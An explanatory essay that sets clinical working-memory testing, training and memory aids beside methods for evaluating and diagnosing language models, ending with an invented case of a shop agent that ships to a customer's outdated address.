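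According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, the errands test predicts everyday difficulties better than tests of single abilities. But it takes time, requires the cooperation of local businesses and is hard to repeat in the same form elsewhere. It also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A patient who comes back without the stamps may have forgotten them, planned the route badly or been distracted, so the clinician still needs narrower tests to choose a remedy.

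### Training the ability or working around it

A clinician can try to strengthen a patient's working memory or give the patient something that makes it less necessary. Training programs take the first approach, usually with computer tasks that get harder as the person improves. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme (2013), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, pooled 23 studies of children and adults. These were the average gains over control groups immediately after training:

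| Outcome | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Verbal working memory | 0.79 |
| Visuospatial working memory | 0.52 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 |

The gain in verbal working memory had faded by later follow-up tests. In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Hulme reviewed 87 publications and found no convincing benefit for reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group had also done some kind of training. The gains are narrow even within working memory. A 2017 meta-analysis of n-back training by Anna Soveri and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations on n-back tasks that people hadn't practised, but only about 0.2 on other working-memory tasks.

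External aids have a better record. Barbara Wilson and colleagues (2001) gave pagers to people with memory and planning problems, many of whom had had a brain injury. The pagers reminded them of tasks such as taking medicine and keeping appointments, and more than 80% of those who completed the 16-week trial did significantly better at these tasks with the pager than before. Matthew Jamieson and colleagues (2014) pooled seven group studies of memory technology, covering 147 people, and found an average benefit of 1.27 standard deviations.

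These figures aren't directly comparable with the training results, because a study of pagers measures the tasks that the pager prompts, while the disappointing training results concern tasks that weren't practised. A pager that reminds someone to take pills doesn't improve her memory, and she may still forget anything that wasn't entered into it. But if the goal is to get her to take the pills, the pager is the better choice. The accountant's clinician recommended paper for the same reason.

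### What NeuroCognition scores predict

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on their NeuroCognition battery. Average scores on the battery correlated strongly with scores on general benchmarks, but scores on its box search and card sorting tests correlated only weakly with outside tests of similar skills. All these correlations are uncertain because so few models were tested. The plausible ranges in this table are calculated from the correlations and the number of models.

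| NeuroCognition score | Outside benchmark | Correlation | *p* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole battery | Average of 11 general benchmarks | .86 | .001 | .50 to .97 |
| Box search, hard text version | Question about a long text | .43 | .21 | −.27 to .83 |
| Card sorting, hard text version | Change of task | .24 | .50 | −.46 to .76 |

The first correlation is high, but it may only show that more capable models do better at most things. Ordinary benchmarks share a strong general factor. If the battery and the benchmark average each correlated at .93 with general capability and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at .93 × .93, or about .86. Such a correlation would help an evaluator choose the best model overall, but not predict which jobs a particular model will fail at.

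To show that a test predicts something specific, an evaluator has to remove the effect of general capability. If $x$ is the card-sorting score, $y$ is success at a job in which the rules change, and $g$ is general capability, the remaining correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose card sorting correlates at .6 with success at the job, and both correlate at .75 with general capability. After controlling for general capability, the correlation between card sorting and job success is (.60 − .5625)/.4375, or about .09, so card sorting would add almost nothing to a prediction based on general capability.

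The two matched pairs should have provided better evidence of specific prediction. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute their weak correlations to a difference in intensity. The box search, for example, requires a decision on every turn, while the long text requires one answer at the end. This may be right, but the data can't confirm it, because with ten models a correlation has to reach .63 to be significant. An evaluator would need about 40 unrelated models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of .43. Haznitrama and colleagues also suggest that raising a model's scores on their battery would improve its performance on related real-world tasks. Correlations across different models can't show that, because nobody raised a model's score and then tested it again.

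Knowing what people find hard isn't a reliable substitute for this evidence. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the versions of the box search and card sorting by difficulty for each person and each model. Two people's rankings typically correlated at .79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human one at .72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at .79, but for the other eight models the correlation was close to zero or negative.

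### Starting from what the task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead begin by rating each question on 18 scales they wrote, which run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people.

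The next step is to measure a model's abilities on the same scales. For logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues select questions on which no other demand is higher than the logical one, and plot the model's success rate against the demand. They fit a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. With $k = 1$, a model with an ability of 4 would answer 73% of level-3 questions correctly and 27% of level-5 questions. Unlike a clinical score, $a$ doesn't depend on a comparison group, so adding or removing other models doesn't change it.

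Zhou and colleagues use such profiles to explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored only 59.1% on GPQA, a science test with lower reasoning demands than the easier olympiad problems, because GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

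For numerical predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model, using the demand ratings and a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer. They measure its accuracy by the chance that it gives a question the model gets right a higher probability of success than one it gets wrong. A score of .5 is no better than chance. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text and with a simpler classifier based on the words in the question. These are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the better ones:

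| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | .84 | .84 | .81 |
| From new tasks | .81 | .79 | .74 |
| From new benchmarks | .75 | .69 | .48 |

The main advantage of the demand ratings is therefore on unfamiliar material, which matters most to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new job. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number seems to be the method's score of .88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. Its score for GPT-4o on new benchmarks was .83.

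Prediction was harder for some of the stronger models. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from .85 on familiar tasks to .71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. The scales cover only text, and all 15 models are now old. The preprint also reports that six of the 18 scales predict almost as well as the full set, so good predictions don't prove that the scales correspond to 18 separate abilities.

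Working memory isn't one of the 18 scales, so this method can't confirm or rule out a working-memory deficit. The preprint argues that the concept is "not very insightful for AI systems". The nearest scale, attention and scanning, measures how much a task requires finding particular details in a mass of information. It may be more useful to a developer than a working-memory scale. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations, varies mainly in this demand and much less in the calculations. A model that scores badly on the benchmark may need help finding the right numbers in a patient's notes, and extra arithmetic training might not help.

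### Notes, hints and external memory for models

Haznitrama and colleagues also tried simple aids. For the box search and card sorting, they gave models automatic notes on every turn that restated the current situation and earlier moves. For the abstract-reasoning test, in which the model completes a grid of patterns, they added hints about which kinds of pattern to look for.

None of these aids had a statistically significant average effect. Notes came closest on the hard image version of card sorting (*p* = .052), but that was one of four comparisons. The hints made little difference to most models. Removing written reasoning worked better on multiple-choice grids made of text, where all four models that Haznitrama and colleagues could test without it improved. They suggest that long reasoning made the models more likely to be distracted by the wrong options.

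They expected notes to help little in the box search because the models could already reread their moves. They argue that the remaining difficulty is manipulating that information. But notes that restate the current situation should make manipulation easier too, because the model no longer has to work out the situation from a list of moves. Either the lack of a clear benefit counts against their explanation, or the trial was too small to detect a benefit. In card sorting, the notes included the model's current guess at the rule, so if they do help there, they may be doing part of the task for the model.

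External memory has clearer benefits when the software would otherwise delete something the model needs, as in the hangman games of Baldelli and colleagues. It can also help agents, which are language models that can use software to take actions such as searching or placing orders. In an internal test of long searches that Anthropic reported in September 2025, automatically deleting old search results from the context window raised agents' performance by 29%. Letting them also save notes to files brought the total gain to 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing text, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to better memory.

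### Why training on the test proves little

A developer could try to repair a weakness by training the model on the test that revealed it. Haznitrama and colleagues propose using their test battery to improve models, and a program can generate endless new items for it. New items prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn a routine. In card sorting, it could try colour, shape and number in turn and keep whichever works. Its score would rise, but it might be no better at noticing a rule change in actual use, such as a shop's new returns policy.

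In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, SF, whose digit span rose from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, largely because he had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When they tested him with letters, his span fell back to about six. After the practice, digit span was no longer a reasonable measure of his short-term memory.

Ordinary patients improve a little just from taking a test before. On the accountant's Wechsler scale, healthy people's working-memory index rises by about 3 points when they repeat the test within a few weeks. To judge whether a patient has really improved, the clinician can subtract this practice effect and compare the rest with measurement error:

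$$\frac{x_2 - x_1 - \text{practice}}{SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two scores and $r$ is the retest reliability. Suppose the accountant scores 84 after six months, and the reliability is .88. The result is (84 − 76 − 3)/7.35, or about 0.7. Someone whose ability hadn't changed would gain at least that much about a quarter of the time. She would need a score of about 91 before the clinician could be fairly confident that she had improved.

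Comparisons between models need a similar correction, because developers differ in how much they prepare their models for particular kinds of test. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, recommend giving every model the same task-related training before comparing them. To test whether training improved an ability, a developer can use the design of the better working-memory studies. She trains one copy of the model on card sorting and another, for the same length of time, on something unrelated. She then tests both copies on new tasks in which rules change and on equally hard tasks in which they don't. If the first copy does better than the second only when rules change, even on tasks unlike card sorting, its flexibility has probably improved.

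### An agent that uses an old address

An invented case shows how an evaluator could get from a failure to a repair. An online shop uses an agent to answer customers and send out orders. A customer has moved several times and mentioned each new address in a long conversation, and the agent sends her parcel to an old address. At least six faults could produce this mistake, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent has a bad memory.

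| Possible cause | What to check or change | Result if this is the cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new address never reached the model | Read the exact text it received | The new address is missing | Fix the software that selects the text |
| The shipping tool used a saved address | Compare the model's order with the label | The order has the new address | Fix the tool |
| The model misunderstood which address to use | Tell it to use the latest one | Errors mostly stop | Rewrite the instructions |
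| The conversation is too long | Replace old addresses with unrelated text of the same length | Errors continue | Shorten the conversation |
| Old addresses compete with the new one | Make the same replacement | Errors mostly stop | Keep only the current address |
| The model doesn't check the address without a reminder | Ask it directly for the latest address | It answers correctly | Add a compulsory check before shipping |

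The evaluator freezes the model and runs 200 new conversations in each condition. In the original set-up, the agent uses an old address in 60 conversations (30%). In all 60, the text contains the new address but the model enters the old one, so neither missing text nor the shipping tool caused these errors.

Telling the agent to use the latest address reduces errors by only two percentage points, to 28%. Chance could easily produce that difference with samples of this size, so a misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. When the evaluator asks directly for the latest address, the agent is still wrong 27% of the time, so it isn't just failing to check. But errors fall to 4% when she replaces the old addresses with the same amount of unrelated text. Competition between addresses can explain this drop, whereas length alone can't. She also varies the number of old addresses and finds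 that errors rise with it.

The repair is to store one current address in a separate field, overwrite it whenever the customer moves, and remove old addresses from the text the agent sees. Errors fall to 2%. The evidence for competition comes from the comparison conditions rather than from this success, because showing the agent one clearly labelled address would also have helped if the new address had been missing or the agent had needed a reminder. The diagnosis also gives the shop a reason not to pay for a larger model, which might not have solved the problem, since larger models weren't reliably better at reporting the latest of many values in the tests by Chattaraj and Raj.

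If the diagnosis is right, the agent should also confuse other details that customers revise, such as delivery dates and quantities, but it should rarely confuse details they give only once. The evaluator can test this before anyone complains. If the agent handles revised dates well, the fault is narrower than she thought, and the shop needs to repair only the handling of addresses.

She should also check whether the repair causes new failures. A customer may ask for a gift to go to her old flat, where her sister now lives, and an agent that sees only the current address won't have the old one. The shop can keep old addresses in a separate record, which the agent opens only when a customer asks about one.
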